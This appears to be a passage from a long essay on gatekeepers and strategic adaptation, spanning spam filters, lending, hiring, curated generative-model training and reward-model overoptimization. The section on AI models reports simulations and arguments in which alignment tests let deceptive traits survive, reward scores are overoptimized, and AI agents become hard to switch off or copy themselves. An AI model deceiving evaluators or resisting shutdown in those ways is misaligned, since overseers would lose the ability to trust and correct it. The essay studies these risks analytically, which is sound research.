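- β measures how strongly a shift in the data can pull on the model during training. Technically, it limits how fast the slope of the training loss, the error that training minimises, can change.
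- γ measures how firmly the loss holds the model in place. If the loss curves steeply upwards on both sides of its minimum, γ is large and the best parameters move little.

Changing the model by one unit shifts the data by up to ε, and the shifted data change the next model by up to εβ/γ. When εβ/γ is below 1, each round of retraining changes the model less than the previous round did, so the changes shrink toward zero.

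Suppose a filter estimates the average number of links in spam, and its training loss is half the squared error. Both β and γ are then 1, so the condition is ε < 1. Spammers use fewer links when the estimate is high, and their new average is 12 − ε × (current estimate). If ε is 0.5 and the first estimate is 12, the next four are 6, 9, 7.5 and 8.25, and they approach 8. If ε is 1.2 and the first estimate is 6, the next four are 4.8, 6.2, 4.5 and 6.6, and the swings keep growing because the spammers overreact each time.

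The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a process that violates it may still settle. It applies only when the loss has a single, well-curved minimum, as in some forms of logistic regression but not in large neural networks. The basic theorem also assumes that the whole population has responded to one model before the operator trains the next, but some spammers respond in days and others take years.

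### Why a settled rule may be a poor one

Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that result from its own use. Retraining on those data leaves the model unchanged. But a different model might lead to different data and make fewer errors on them. Retraining does not account for this possibility, because it treats the latest data as fixed.

The pass-mark example shows the difference. It has two people for every point. When the mark is 70, the 20 unqualified people with true scores from 60 to 70 raise their scores to exactly 70. Suppose the operator retrains after each round by choosing the whole-number mark that would have made the fewest errors on the latest scores. A mark of 71 would have excluded these 20 people while rejecting only two qualified ones, so the operator raises the mark to 71.

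People respond to each new mark, and the operator keeps raising it until it reaches 75. Twenty people then score exactly 75, and half of them are unqualified. A mark of 76 would exclude those 10 unqualified people, but according to the latest data it would also reject 12 qualified people. The operator therefore stays at 75 and passes 10 unqualified people in every round. A mark of 80 would produce no errors, but the operator cannot discover this from data collected at 75.

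The theorem does not cover this example, because a count of errors is not a smooth loss, but the same distinction between a stable model and the best one applies. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that, under suitable conditions, the two are close together when people hardly respond to the model, so settling on a stable model is most reassuring in that case.

### Gatekeepers and users that adapt at different speeds

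Performative prediction has one operator and a population that responds in full each round. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* instead models many lenders and many borrowers, who all gradually switch to whatever earns more. A parameter r sets how quickly lenders switch relative to borrowers, so when r is 5, lenders adapt five times as fast.

Each lender is either moderate or strict. Qualified borrowers can leave their applications as they are or pay to strengthen them. Unqualified borrowers can fake a better application cheaply or pay more to become qualified.

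| | Qualified, no change | Qualified, strengthens application | Unqualified, fakes | Unqualified, improves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate lender | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts by mistake | Accepts |
| Strict lender | Rejects by mistake | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects by mistake |

Unqualified borrowers never do better by improving than by faking, so they all end up faking. The lenders can then settle on all being strict or all being moderate. If they are all strict, they make no mistakes, but every qualified borrower has to strengthen their application. If they are all moderate, qualified borrowers don't have to do this, but the lenders accept every faker.

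The moderate outcome is stable only if enough borrowers are qualified. A moderate lender gains ρ on each repaid loan and loses λ on each default, so the qualified share must exceed λ/(λ + ρ). With a gain of 20 and a loss of 50, the threshold is about 71%.

In one setting, where 85% of borrowers were qualified, the moderate outcome earned lenders an average of 9.5 per applicant (0.85 × 20 − 0.15 × 50), compared with 17 when all lenders were strict. Yet lenders that adapted faster reached the moderate outcome more often. It resulted from 30% of the starting points when both sides adapted at the same speed and 52% when lenders adapted five times as fast.

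The equations suggest why. Qualified borrowers have a reason to strengthen their applications as long as more than 10% of lenders are strict. Once most have done so, a strict lender can accept them and still keep out the fakers, so it benefits from being strict. If lenders become moderate quickly enough, too few qualified borrowers strengthen their applications for this to happen. Each lender does what benefits it most at the time, but they all lose the protection that strictness would have given them. The speed of the change affects which stable outcome the population reaches, but not which outcomes are stable.

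The paper contrasts this with a 2021 study by Tijana Zrnic and colleagues, in which a single decision-maker that updated faster reduced the risk for both sides. The paper suggests that the results differ because its own model includes many competing lenders. Neither result shows that faster retraining is better or worse in general. Slow retraining has an obvious drawback for a spam filter, because senders can change tactics within a week. The lending model does not include this drawback, because its borrowers have only one way to fake.

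### Better detection and advice to rejected applicants

In another version of the lending model, moderate lenders detect every fake, so unqualified borrowers can get a loan only by improving. When half of the borrowers were qualified, 96% of starting points led to an outcome with moderate lenders, qualified borrowers who pay nothing extra and unqualified borrowers who improve. This is the best result in the paper, but it requires lenders to catch every fake without setting a stricter standard, which spam filters have never achieved.

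In another version, moderate lenders can't detect fakes, but strict lenders offer algorithmic recourse, meaning they tell rejected borrowers how to qualify and accept those who follow the advice. When strategies started out evenly mixed, about 65% of lenders ended up strict and all unqualified borrowers improved. Qualified borrowers still had to pay for stronger applications.

When most lenders were moderate and most unqualified borrowers were improving at the start, the population cycled instead of settling. Faking spread because moderate lenders accepted it, so more lenders became strict. Unqualified borrowers then had to improve, which made it safe for lenders to be moderate again. With the paper's standard values, the cycle centres on 92% of lenders being moderate and 20% of unqualified borrowers faking. Qualified borrowers pay nothing extra during the cycle, so it is better for them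 than the settled outcome. A system that keeps changing is therefore not necessarily doing worse than one that settles.

Advice would lose much of its value if it also helped people fake, because its benefits depend on strict lenders still detecting fakes after explaining what they want. When enough borrowers were qualified, the outcome with moderate lenders and universal faking became stable again, and faster lenders were again more likely to reach it.

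Both honest and dishonest email senders adopted SenderID, a system introduced in 2004 that let a mail server check whether a message came from the domain it named. Heckerman and colleagues report that spammers at first used it more than legitimate senders did, by registering new domains and setting up valid records for them, so passing the check was not evidence that a message was wanted. The check became useful as filters learned which verified domains had a good reputation, because spammers could no longer easily impersonate a trusted company.

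### When there are only a few gatekeepers

The lending model assumes infinitely many lenders and borrowers, which rules out chance events. Couto, Barsotti and Santos follow up their earlier paper with finite populations in *Population size effects on strategic classification dynamics* (2026). Lenders and borrowers copy more successful members of their own group, with some randomness, and occasionally try a strategy at random.

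With 100 lenders and 200 borrowers, half of them qualified, perfect detection almost always led to the good outcome, where lenders are moderate and borrowers improve honestly. With ten lenders and 290 borrowers, the population spent about 14% of its time in the outcome where lenders are strict, qualified borrowers pay extra and unqualified ones fake. Accuracy was just as high in the second case, so lenders looking only at their error rates would not have noticed the difference.

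With ten lenders, one that becomes strict by chance needs only nine others to follow. Once all ten are strict, the borrowers soon adjust and the change is hard to reverse. But when moderate lenders could not detect fakes and 80% of borrowers were qualified, the strict outcome was most common with about 30 lenders and less common with more or fewer.

Email has a few dominant providers, so it loosely resembles the case with ten lenders, though large providers test their filters on their own data rather than copying a competitor at random. Still, a provider that tightened its requirements by mistake could burden legitimate senders everywhere, and once those senders had complied, the provider might not see that burden in its accuracy figures.

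## AI models and training data as the screened population

Spammers and borrowers have to find out what passes and then imitate it, often imperfectly. Copying is much more exact when the subjects are AI models. A developer can use a scoring model to pick a model's best outputs and train the next model on them. It can also test several models, build on the highest-scoring one and drop the rest. Either way, what passes goes directly and almost completely into the next round.

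### Repeated curation of training data

The image generator Midjourney offers four versions of each picture, and the user picks one to enlarge. JourneyDB, a public dataset, collects the images that users picked. If a developer trains a new generator on this dataset, those users have screened its training data. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when this cycle of generation, selection and training repeats.

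In their model, the generator produces K samples, and a chooser keeps sample x with probability

e^r(x) / (e^r(x₁) + … + e^r(x_K)),

where r(x) is the sample's score. The next generator learns to reproduce the mix of kept samples. When K is very large, each kind of output changes its share according to

new share = old share × e^r(x) / (average of e^r).

This is the discrete-time replicator equation, with e^r as the success rate. A smaller K slows the change, because no output can become more than K times as common in one round.

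Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r rises in each round by at least

((K − 1)/K) × Var(e^r) / e^r*,

where r* is the highest score that the original generator can reach. The more the outputs differ in score, the faster the average rises. The differences then shrink towards zero, and in the end the generator produces only top-scoring outputs. Outputs that tie for the top score keep their original proportions, so variety survives only where it makes no difference to the score.

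Suppose half of a generator's images are bright and half are dark. The chooser sees two at a time and, given one of each, picks the bright one 75% of the time. The table compares training only on the chosen images with training on an equal mix of chosen images and real photographs. Half of the photographs are bright.

| Rounds completed | Bright images, chosen images only | Bright images, half real photographs |
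|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 63% | 56% |
| 2 | 74% | 59% |
| 3 | 84% | 61% |
| 4 | 91% | 61% |
| 5 | 95% | 62% |

Real data prevents the collapse, but the share of bright images still shifts, levelling off just below 62%, much as it did in the 60/40 example when half of the arrivals came from outside. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r stays above its level in the real data, and that the generator stays within a fixed distance of the real data if curated samples make up less than 1/K of the training set. With four images to choose from, that threshold is a quarter. No kind of image can then become more than 1.5 times as common as in the real data if the curated share is 10%, or more than four times as common if it is 20%. A share above the threshold does not always cause a collapse, as the example shows.

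The researchers tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In each round, a generator produced 50,000 images and the chooser kept 2,500. When the score was a classifier's confidence that the image showed an aeroplane, the output collapsed towards aeroplanes within ten rounds. They next scored images by the classifier's confidence in whichever class it rated most likely. This score was not designed to favour any class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, so the classes' shares of the output grew more unequal. When real images made up two-thirds of the training data, the classes stayed roughly equal and the average score still rose before levelling off.

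These guarantees assume that the generator learns the mix perfectly and that the score never changes. They also require real data that the same preferences have not shaped, which may become harder to find if photographers start to imitate popular AI images. A follow-up, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), found that a limited amount of real data did not protect the generator when some of the curation was malicious.

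### When the learned score and the true score separate

The theory above describes the score used for selection, which may differ from what the operator wants. Developers of language models often use a reward model, which learns from examples to predict which of two answers people will prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, measured the effect of selecting harder for a reward model's score. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of the true preferences and trained a second reward model on examples it had labelled. As they selected harder for the second model's score, that score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell. This happened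 both when they trained the language model by reinforcement learning and when they generated many answers and kept the one the second model scored highest.

They measured the strength of selection by the divergence D, which is how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. With d as the square root of D, the gain in gold score under reinforcement learning followed

R(d) = d(a − b log d),

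where a and b depend on the reward model and its training data. If a is 1 and b is 0.4, the gold score peaks when d is about 4.5 and falls below its starting level when d passes 12. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgments as the true score.

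The early work left open how the safe amount of selection depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an answer. With M comparisons between pairs of answers, the largest achievable gain in true score is roughly proportional to

√min(D, log M).

Selecting harder helps until D reaches about log M. Beyond that point, the data cannot support further gain, and the true score may fall. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the maximum gain by only about 40%.

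As in the 2022 study, their experiments used a model in place of human preferences. This gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the experiments used up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest learned reward model, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 99.0% for a plain logarithm and 57.1% for a straight-line increase with M. These results are strong evidence for steeply diminishing returns but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

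Ferbach and colleagues show that, when K is very large, t rounds of curation have the same effect as one round of preference training with a penalty of 1/t for moving away from the original model, so the penalty weakens with each round. If scores start out normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, D is t²/2 after t rounds, or 8 after four. Picking the best of 8,192 answers, the strongest selection in Aouad and colleagues' best-of-many tests, also gives a D of about 8. A developer who curates with the same learned score for several generations could therefore pass the peak without selecting especially hard in any one of them.

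### A simulation of alignment tests

Developers also select among whole models, partly with alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its evaluators want. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) treats these tests as selection on a population. Each simulated model is a collection of "beliefs". Each belief has a signal, which measures how good it looks on the test, and a true value, which measures how much good or harm it does. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if its signal is positive and its true value is negative.

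Each test question activates some of a model's beliefs, and the model's fitness F is the average signal of those beliefs over all the questions. Model i becomes the parent of each model in the next generation with probability

e^(βFᵢ) / (sum of e^(βF) over all models),

which has the same form as the chooser's rule in image curation. The parameter β sets the strength of selection. When β is 15, a model that scores 0.1 higher than another has about 4.5 times as many successors. True value has no direct effect on reproduction.

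In the simplest version, successors were exact copies. The outcome depended mostly on the correlation between signal and true value. With no correlation, 35% of beliefs ended up deceptive, and with a perfect correlation none did. Stronger selection mainly made the population settle sooner.

Another version drew beliefs from three groups: benign beliefs, deceptive beliefs that looked just as good on the test, and neutral beliefs that looked worse. When the deceptive group made up 10% of beliefs at the start, about 32% were counted as deceptive at the end. Comparing these two figures exaggerates the change. The test scores the benign and deceptive groups equally, so it can only remove neutral beliefs. If the other 90% were split evenly between benign and neutral beliefs, removing every neutral belief would raise the deceptive group's share to about 18%. Much of the remaining difference probably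 arises because the final figure also counts neutral beliefs whose true value happens to be slightly negative.

Eicher then added mutation, which randomly replaces some inherited beliefs. With strong selection, the average test score rose from 0.70 to 0.96, but selecting on a test can also favour traits the test misses, and average true value did not improve. It was slightly lower under strong selection (−0.083) than under weak selection (−0.058).

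The last version compared several remedies with a baseline that had a fixed test and no mutation.

| Change | Effect on test score | Effect on true value |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the test questions | No clear change | −0.060 |
| Making the signal track true value better over time | −0.101 | +0.048 (borderline) |
| Both, with mutation | No clear change | +0.122 |

The combination also reduced the deceptive share of beliefs by 8.7 percentage points, compared with 4.4 points for the better signal alone. Eicher concludes that no single remedy is enough. But the simulation did not include pairs of remedies, so it is unclear whether all three were necessary.

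### How closely the simulation matches real development

It is reasonable to compare AI models to a screened population. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) also treats whole trained models as members of an evolving population, with benchmark scores as fitness, and fine-tuning, distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and next-generation training as reproduction. Eicher adds that models with high scores attract more use and funding, and so have more descendants.

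The simulation matches real AI development less well in its details. Eicher's mutations are random, whereas developers choose most of their changes for a reason. The simulation also treats beliefs as independent and evaluators as identical, but real beliefs affect one another and real evaluators look for different things. Most importantly, harm has no consequences in the simulation. A real developer can withdraw a model that causes harm, and one failure may discredit a whole line of models. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) points out that instances with the same weights can all fail at once. The simulation's percentages are not forecasts, but it is good evidence that its selection rule can preserve harmful traits that the test cannot detect.

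### Hendrycks's argument

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) makes the much broader claim that selection will tend to produce AI systems that act against human interests. Hendrycks starts by arguing that AI agents will meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. They will differ in their goals and abilities. New agents will resemble old ones because developers modify earlier versions, reuse data and designs, and imitate rivals. Some agents will also spread more than others.

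Hendrycks argues that being useful helps an agent spread, but so does merely appearing useful. An agent that is hard to switch off, perhaps because a business depends on it, will outlast one that is easy to remove. He also expects an agent told not to get caught breaking the law to outperform one told never to break it, because the first has more options. He calls such traits selfish, meaning only that they spread the agent's own information at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends anything.

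Hendrycks expects competition to stop developers from selecting against these traits. He expects companies and armed forces that hand more decisions to AI to beat those that hold back, and careful developers to lose ground to careless ones. As evidence, he cites the move from programs whose rules people could inspect to neural networks that even their developers do not fully understand. AI generations can also be very short, so the changes could come quickly.

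### The domestication reply

Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding also meets them, yet it has produced many meek and obedient breeds because breeders stopped aggressive dogs from reproducing. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction and what they select for. People currently decide which AI systems to build, release and replace, so the systems are domesticated. Developers also make large planned changes and borrow ideas across companies, which makes the process even less like evolution in the wild.

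Domesticated AI could still be dangerous. Breeders have produced fighting dogs, and an army could select AI for lethality. Boudry and Friederich argue only that selfishness will not arise by default. In response to the point about competition, they cite aviation, which became safer in a competitive market because passengers and regulators demanded safety. They concede that AI is harder to regulate, since it has many more uses and its workings are opaque, but note that breeders bred animals successfully for centuries without understanding genetics.

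Boudry and Friederich criticize the argument that a system might hide its selfishness if it understood how people were selecting it. They say the argument assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain. For natural selection to be the cause, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. They do agree with Hendrycks that the result could be very dangerous if AI systems began to copy themselves and compete without human supervision.

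In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they do not. In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues argue that breeding can also go wrong, because evaluators see only how a complex system behaves and may miss rare catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that dog breeders also judged by what they could see, and that a deployed model's deception does not help it reproduce. He nevertheless supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

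Boudry and Friederich seem right that Lewontin's conditions alone do not predict selfishness. But control over reproduction protects people only from traits they can detect. Farmers who sowed their own lentils controlled what they planted, yet they still sowed the flat-seeded vetch that their sorting had missed. Eicher's simulated evaluators control reproduction completely, and harmful beliefs still persist. Neither case shows that selection will produce a drive for power or self-preservation, which is the part of Hendrycks's argument with the least evidence.

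### Observations that would favour each view

| What to observe | Favours natural selection against human interests | Favours domestication |
|---|---|---|
| Traits that developers try to remove, measured with tests they did not select on | More common in each generation | Rarer in each generation |
| Models that are hard to switch off or replace | Outlast rivals of equal quality | Lose customers or face withdrawal |
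| Models with weaker safety constraints | Gain users from equally capable rivals | Lose users, especially after accidents |
| Copying | Agents copy themselves, and inherited differences affect which copies spread | Each new model still needs a human decision |

A single case of deception doesn't support either view, because ordinary training could have produced it. If a system copies itself in an experiment, that shows it is able to, but an evolving population would also need inherited differences that affect how well the copies spread. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) want regulators to assess whether a deployed system meets these conditions and to set measurable thresholds for intervening.

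Even a steady rise in an unwanted trait would need careful interpretation. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) proposes tracking risks from each model to its successors and warns that harmful incidents may increase only because models are used more. A further check, based on Price's equation, is to compare the candidate models that developers build on with those they drop. If the models they build on have more of the trait, selection is spreading it. If the two groups are alike and the trait still increases, it is arising during training, and changing how developers choose among models would do little to stop it.

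## How a long-lived gatekeeper can stay accurate

A developer can keep testing an AI model that it has decided not to build on, but few other operators can keep testing what they reject. A lender doesn't find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and an employer doesn't see how a rejected applicant would have done the job. They learn only from the subjects they admitted, however often they retrain the gatekeeper.

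### What a gatekeeper cannot learn from its own decisions

Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because a decision determines which outcomes (labels) anyone can observe. It can arise without any gaming. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) studies it in models that predict acute coronary syndrome from heart recordings. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other examples from hiring, credit, child welfare and content moderation. Medical researchers have long known a related problem, in which estimates of a test's accuracy are wrong because only some patients get the definitive test.

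Retraining corrects wrongful admissions but not wrongful rejections. Suppose an employer hires people whose estimated chance of success is at least 30%. Its model estimates a 40% chance for career changers, whose true chance is 20%, and a 20% chance for self-taught applicants, whose true chance is 40%. The employer hires career changers, sees most of them fail, retrains the model and stops hiring them. It never hires self-taught applicants, so it gets no data that would correct its estimate for them. Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2025) similarly conclude in *Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing* that a lender learning only from the loans it approves can end up with a threshold that is too high.

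Monedo, a lender that made small loans in Spain, collected repayment data missing from its records by approving 1,967 applications at random, including some it would normally have rejected. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that 66% of the randomly approved borrowers fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of those Monedo had accepted in the usual way.

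Monedo had historically accepted 20–40% of applicants. If it accepted 30% and the two samples came from similar applicants, the two figures imply that about 78% of the people it rejected would have fallen behind. Even so, out of every 100 applicants, it would have accepted about 18 good borrowers and rejected about 16 others who were also good.

The operator also overestimates the gatekeeper's accuracy, because it tests the model on the subjects the model rated most favorably. Kozodoi and colleagues simulated a lender that retrained its model 500 times on the loans it had accepted. Based on those loans, the lender would have expected about 1% of its chosen borrowers to default, but the figure among new applicants was 21%.

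An operator can reduce this error without admitting anyone. Kozodoi and colleagues gave the rejected applicants provisional outcomes, drawn at random from an existing model's estimates, and repeated the draw many times. They then measured accuracy on accepted and rejected applicants together. On Monedo's data, this cut the typical error in one standard accuracy measure from 0.12 to 0.01. The measure runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking.

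Guessed outcomes were less useful for training. The best method raised the model's score on the same measure from 0.80 to 0.82, but treating every rejected applicant as a defaulter lowered it to 0.67. The guesses also depend on an earlier model's predictions about rejected applicants. When a gatekeeper stays in place for years, those predictions go out of date as applicants change, and only new outcomes can correct them.

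### Admitting some rejected subjects at random

The most direct way to get new outcomes is to admit a few rejected subjects at random. Suppose an employer does this with 20 applicants a month for a year, and 24 of the 240 succeed. Its estimate of the success rate is 10%, with a standard error of

√(0.1 × 0.9 / 240) ≈ 0.019,

or 1.9 percentage points. The true rate is probably between 6% and 14%. If the employer wants anyone with at least a 20% chance, it now has good evidence that it is right to reject this group as a whole. The price is 216 people who failed.

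The same sample is much weaker evidence about smaller groups. If self-taught applicants make up a tenth of those rejected, the employer has only 24 cases and a standard error of about six points. Detecting change also takes a large sample. With 240 cases a year, a rise in the success rate from 10% to 13% between one year and the next could easily be chance. Halving the standard error takes four times as many cases and results in about four times as many failures.

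The employer also has to weight the results when it retrains. If it would normally reject 2,000 people a month but admits 20 of them at random, each of the 20 should count as 100 applicants. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) tested this combination of randomization and weighting on models that predict laboratory results. In simulated deployments, the combination corrected the gap between observed and actual performance, even when doctors' decisions depended on information missing from the records.

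Random admission is unacceptable where a single failure can do serious harm. An email provider should not deliver malware to find out whether its filter was right, and a developer should not release an AI model that failed a safety test. Both can instead use an isolated environment to examine what they rejected. Lending is a harder case because the lender can observe repayment only by making the loan. About 1,300 of Monedo's randomly approved borrowers fell behind, which may have harmed them as well as the lender.

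### Cheaper ways to explore

Yang and colleagues propose limiting how often a lender approves applicants it would normally reject, and how far below the usual cutoff their scores can be. The lowest score allowed changes as the lender learns. They prove that, for a single score with a single-peaked distribution, the lender's estimates still lose their initial bias.

They also suggest a smaller test, such as a micro-loan before a large loan or a short contract before a permanent job. A smaller test costs less when the subject fails, but it is less informative, because someone who can repay a small loan may still default on a large one. In their analysis, full-sized tests correct the bias faster.

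Operators can also explore where they are most uncertain. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) built a résumé screener that ranks applicants by the optimistic end of its estimate of their chance of success. If two applicants have the same predicted chance but the model has less data on people like the second, the second ranks higher. The data came from a large American company's recruitment for consulting, finance and data science jobs. According to MIT Sloan, the sample covered nearly 90,000 applications over 40 months, and the company rejected about 95% of them on the résumé alone.

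| Who chose the interviewees | Estimated share the company would hire | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Ordinary model, retrained over time | 32% | 4.2% |
| Exploring model | 27% | 24.3% |

The exploring model's hiring rate was five percentage points lower than the ordinary model's, but still far above the recruiters'. The models' figures are estimates, because neither model chose real interviewees. Li and colleagues inferred how people without an interview would have done from similar people who had one. Being hired also reflects the company's own judgment at interview, and the evidence on later job performance covers only a small group. In an extension, Li and colleagues simulated changes in applicants over time, which a long-lived gatekeeper faces, and found that exploring models learned more effectively.

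Insurers have a similar choice when they decide which claims to investigate for fraud. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) argues that always investigating the most suspicious claims can lead an insurer to learn the wrong signs of fraud, and proposes choosing claims at random, with each claim's chance of selection proportional to its predicted probability of fraud. For example, if an insurer is choosing one of ten claims, and one has a 50% probability of fraud while the rest have 5% each, it would choose the most suspicious claim about 53% of the time and each of the others about 5% of the time.

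Exploring can have little effect on a gatekeeper's average performance. *JUBILEE* (2026) simulated debt collection with populations of a million borrowers. Exploring in 8% of decisions lowered the collector's score by about 0.5%. The score is not the same as the cash collected, and a random choice in debt collection probably does less damage than a random loan.

### Features that are costly to fake

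With better outcome data, an operator can see that a feature has stopped predicting the target quality, but only after the fact. The operator can also choose features that are likely to keep predicting it. Features that cause the quality would be ideal but are hard to identify, so operators more often look for features that take a lot of money or effort to fake.

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) provides the best measurements of how burdensome it is for people to change the behavior a gatekeeper scores. The researchers designed their experiment to resemble phone-based lending in Kenya, where lenders score applicants by how they use their phones. They paid people there to change particular phone habits and recorded how much those habits changed. In their model, a person who earns β cents for each extra action takes β/c extra actions a week, where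 c measures how quickly further changes become burdensome.

| Behaviour | Estimated c | Extra actions a week at 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Sending texts | 0.035 | 29 |
| Receiving texts | 0.037 | 27 |
| Making calls | 0.48 | 2 |
| Receiving calls | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Getting texts from more people | 6.04 | 0.2 |

Actions that depend on other people were generally harder to fake, as were complex measures such as how much a person's talk time varies from day to day. Few operators could have ranked these behaviors by intuition according to how hard they were to fake. When the researchers asked 171 people to predict the difficulty, the predictions had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured values.

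Leaving out every feature that is easy to fake would discard useful information. Average battery level, for example, was among the best predictors in the Kenyan data but also among the easiest to change. Excluding all such features could, in some cases, leave the model with no useful ones. A better approach is to keep them but give them less weight.

### Models that anticipate manipulation

The right weight depends on how much people differ in their ability to fake. If everyone sends 29 extra texts, the operator can subtract 29 from each total and recover the true totals. If half of them send 58 extra and the rest send none, subtracting 29 leaves every total wrong. Differences in the ability to fake cause the same problem in job applications.

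For a rule with one feature x and a target y, an ordinary method chooses the constant α and the weight β that minimize the average of

(y − α − βx)².

A method that anticipates manipulation adds the expected response to the feature:

(y − α − β(x + β/c))².

Here x is the person's natural behaviour, and c can differ from person to person.

Suppose y equals x before anyone manipulates it, and x has a variance of 1. Half of the people can't change x, and the other half raise it by 2 for each unit of weight the operator puts on it. An ordinary method sets the weight at 1, so the manipulators' predictions rise by 2. Even after the operator subtracts the average rise, everyone's prediction is wrong by 1. With a weight of 0.6, manipulators raise x by only 1.2, which adds 0.72 to their predictions. Subtracting the average leaves an error of 0.36, or 0.13 when squared. The lower weight also loses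 some real information, which adds 0.16 to the average squared error. The total is 0.29, compared with 1 under the ordinary method.

Repeated retraining may never find such a rule. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), a later version of the Kenya paper, simulates a case with three features. An ordinary rule had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people responded to it. Retraining switched back and forth between two poor rules. Each looked accurate on the data used to fit it, but after a thousand rounds their errors in use were still about 1,100 and 8,400. The rule that anticipated manipulation had an error of about 7. The researchers chose this case to show how much harm manipulation can do, so the difference would often be smaller.

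### The Kenya experiment

The field experiment tested whether this approach works on real people. The team recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 measures of phone use. In the first stage, the app offered participants no incentives in some weeks and paid them for a single behaviour in others, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The researchers used these weeks to estimate people's natural habits and how hard those habits were to change.

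In the final stage, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it classified them as a certain type, such as high earners. The researchers randomly assigned the type, the rule for classifying participants, and whether they could see that rule. Half of the rules came from LASSO, a standard method that picks a few predictive features, and the rest from the method that anticipates manipulation. Participants who could see the rule got its formula and a calculator to work out their payment.

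The table gives the typical error in payments, averaged over all the types.

| | Rule hidden | Rule disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Rule that anticipates manipulation | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23%. An operator that switched to the new method and disclosed its rule at the same time would see error rise by only 9.3%. When both rules were public, the new method's error was 11% lower than the ordinary rule's, a difference unlikely to be chance (p = 0.021). For income alone, the difference was smaller and could easily have been chance.

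This is good evidence that a model can anticipate manipulation well enough to help, but weaker evidence of how much it would help a lender. The experiment didn't involve real loans, and even without incentives the rules explained only about 3% of the variation in income and intelligence. The model of people's behaviour was also only partly right. Its forecast of the new rule's error ($4.02) was close, but it predicted that disclosing the ordinary rule would raise that rule's error to $7.78, when the actual error was $4.64.

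The main weakness for a long-lived gatekeeper is that the difficulty of manipulating a behavior can change. Participants faced a given rule for a week, which left little time to find or share better tricks, and an app that sent texts automatically would make the estimated difficulty of texting useless. An operator would have to repeat the measurements, which may be feasible even if it sees each person only once. Björkegren and colleagues show in a 2026 appendix that estimates from one observation per person, averaged over many random draws, closely match the full results, though estimates from a single such dataset would be noisier.

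Another response to uncertain costs is to train the model to do well across a range of plausible costs, as Levanon and Rosenfeld propose in *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021). Their approach also works with neural networks. They observed that operators did not widely use algorithms of this kind, and blamed the field's strong assumptions and mostly theoretical work.

### Lotteries near the pass mark

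An operator can also make faking less worthwhile by adding randomness to its decisions. In the earlier pass-mark example, where passing is worth 10 points of effort, a published mark of 70 (the true standard) lets in 20 unqualified people who raise their scores.

Suppose the operator replaces the pass mark with a lottery in which the chance of passing rises steadily from zero at a score of 64 to 100% at 76. Each extra point raises the chance of passing by about 8 percentage points but takes effort worth 10% of the value of passing, so nobody gains by faking. The operator passes about three unqualified people and rejects about three qualified ones. A pass mark of 80 would produce no errors, but qualified people would have to spend effort to reach it.

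The lottery works only if every point takes effort. If a language model can add 20 points as easily as one, applicants will use it to raise their scores straight to 76. People may also object when two applicants with the same score get different results. In return, the operator keeps seeing outcomes for people just below 70, whom a fixed pass mark would have excluded.

Deciding some cases at random also slows the spread of a feature through copying. In the 60/40 example, tossing a coin for half of the subjects changes the pass rates to 55% and 45%. After five rounds of full copying, the feature's share is 73% instead of 88%. The coin toss weakens selection for useful qualities just as much, so it makes most sense when the operator suspects that the model is selecting for something irrelevant.

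### Several independent gatekeepers

Using several different gatekeepers reduces selection for any one feature without making each decision random. Suppose subjects are spread evenly over five gatekeepers, and only one favours the feature, passing 60% of subjects with it and 40% of those without. The others pass half of each group. Overall pass rates are 52% and 48%, and after five rounds of full copying the feature's share is only 60%.

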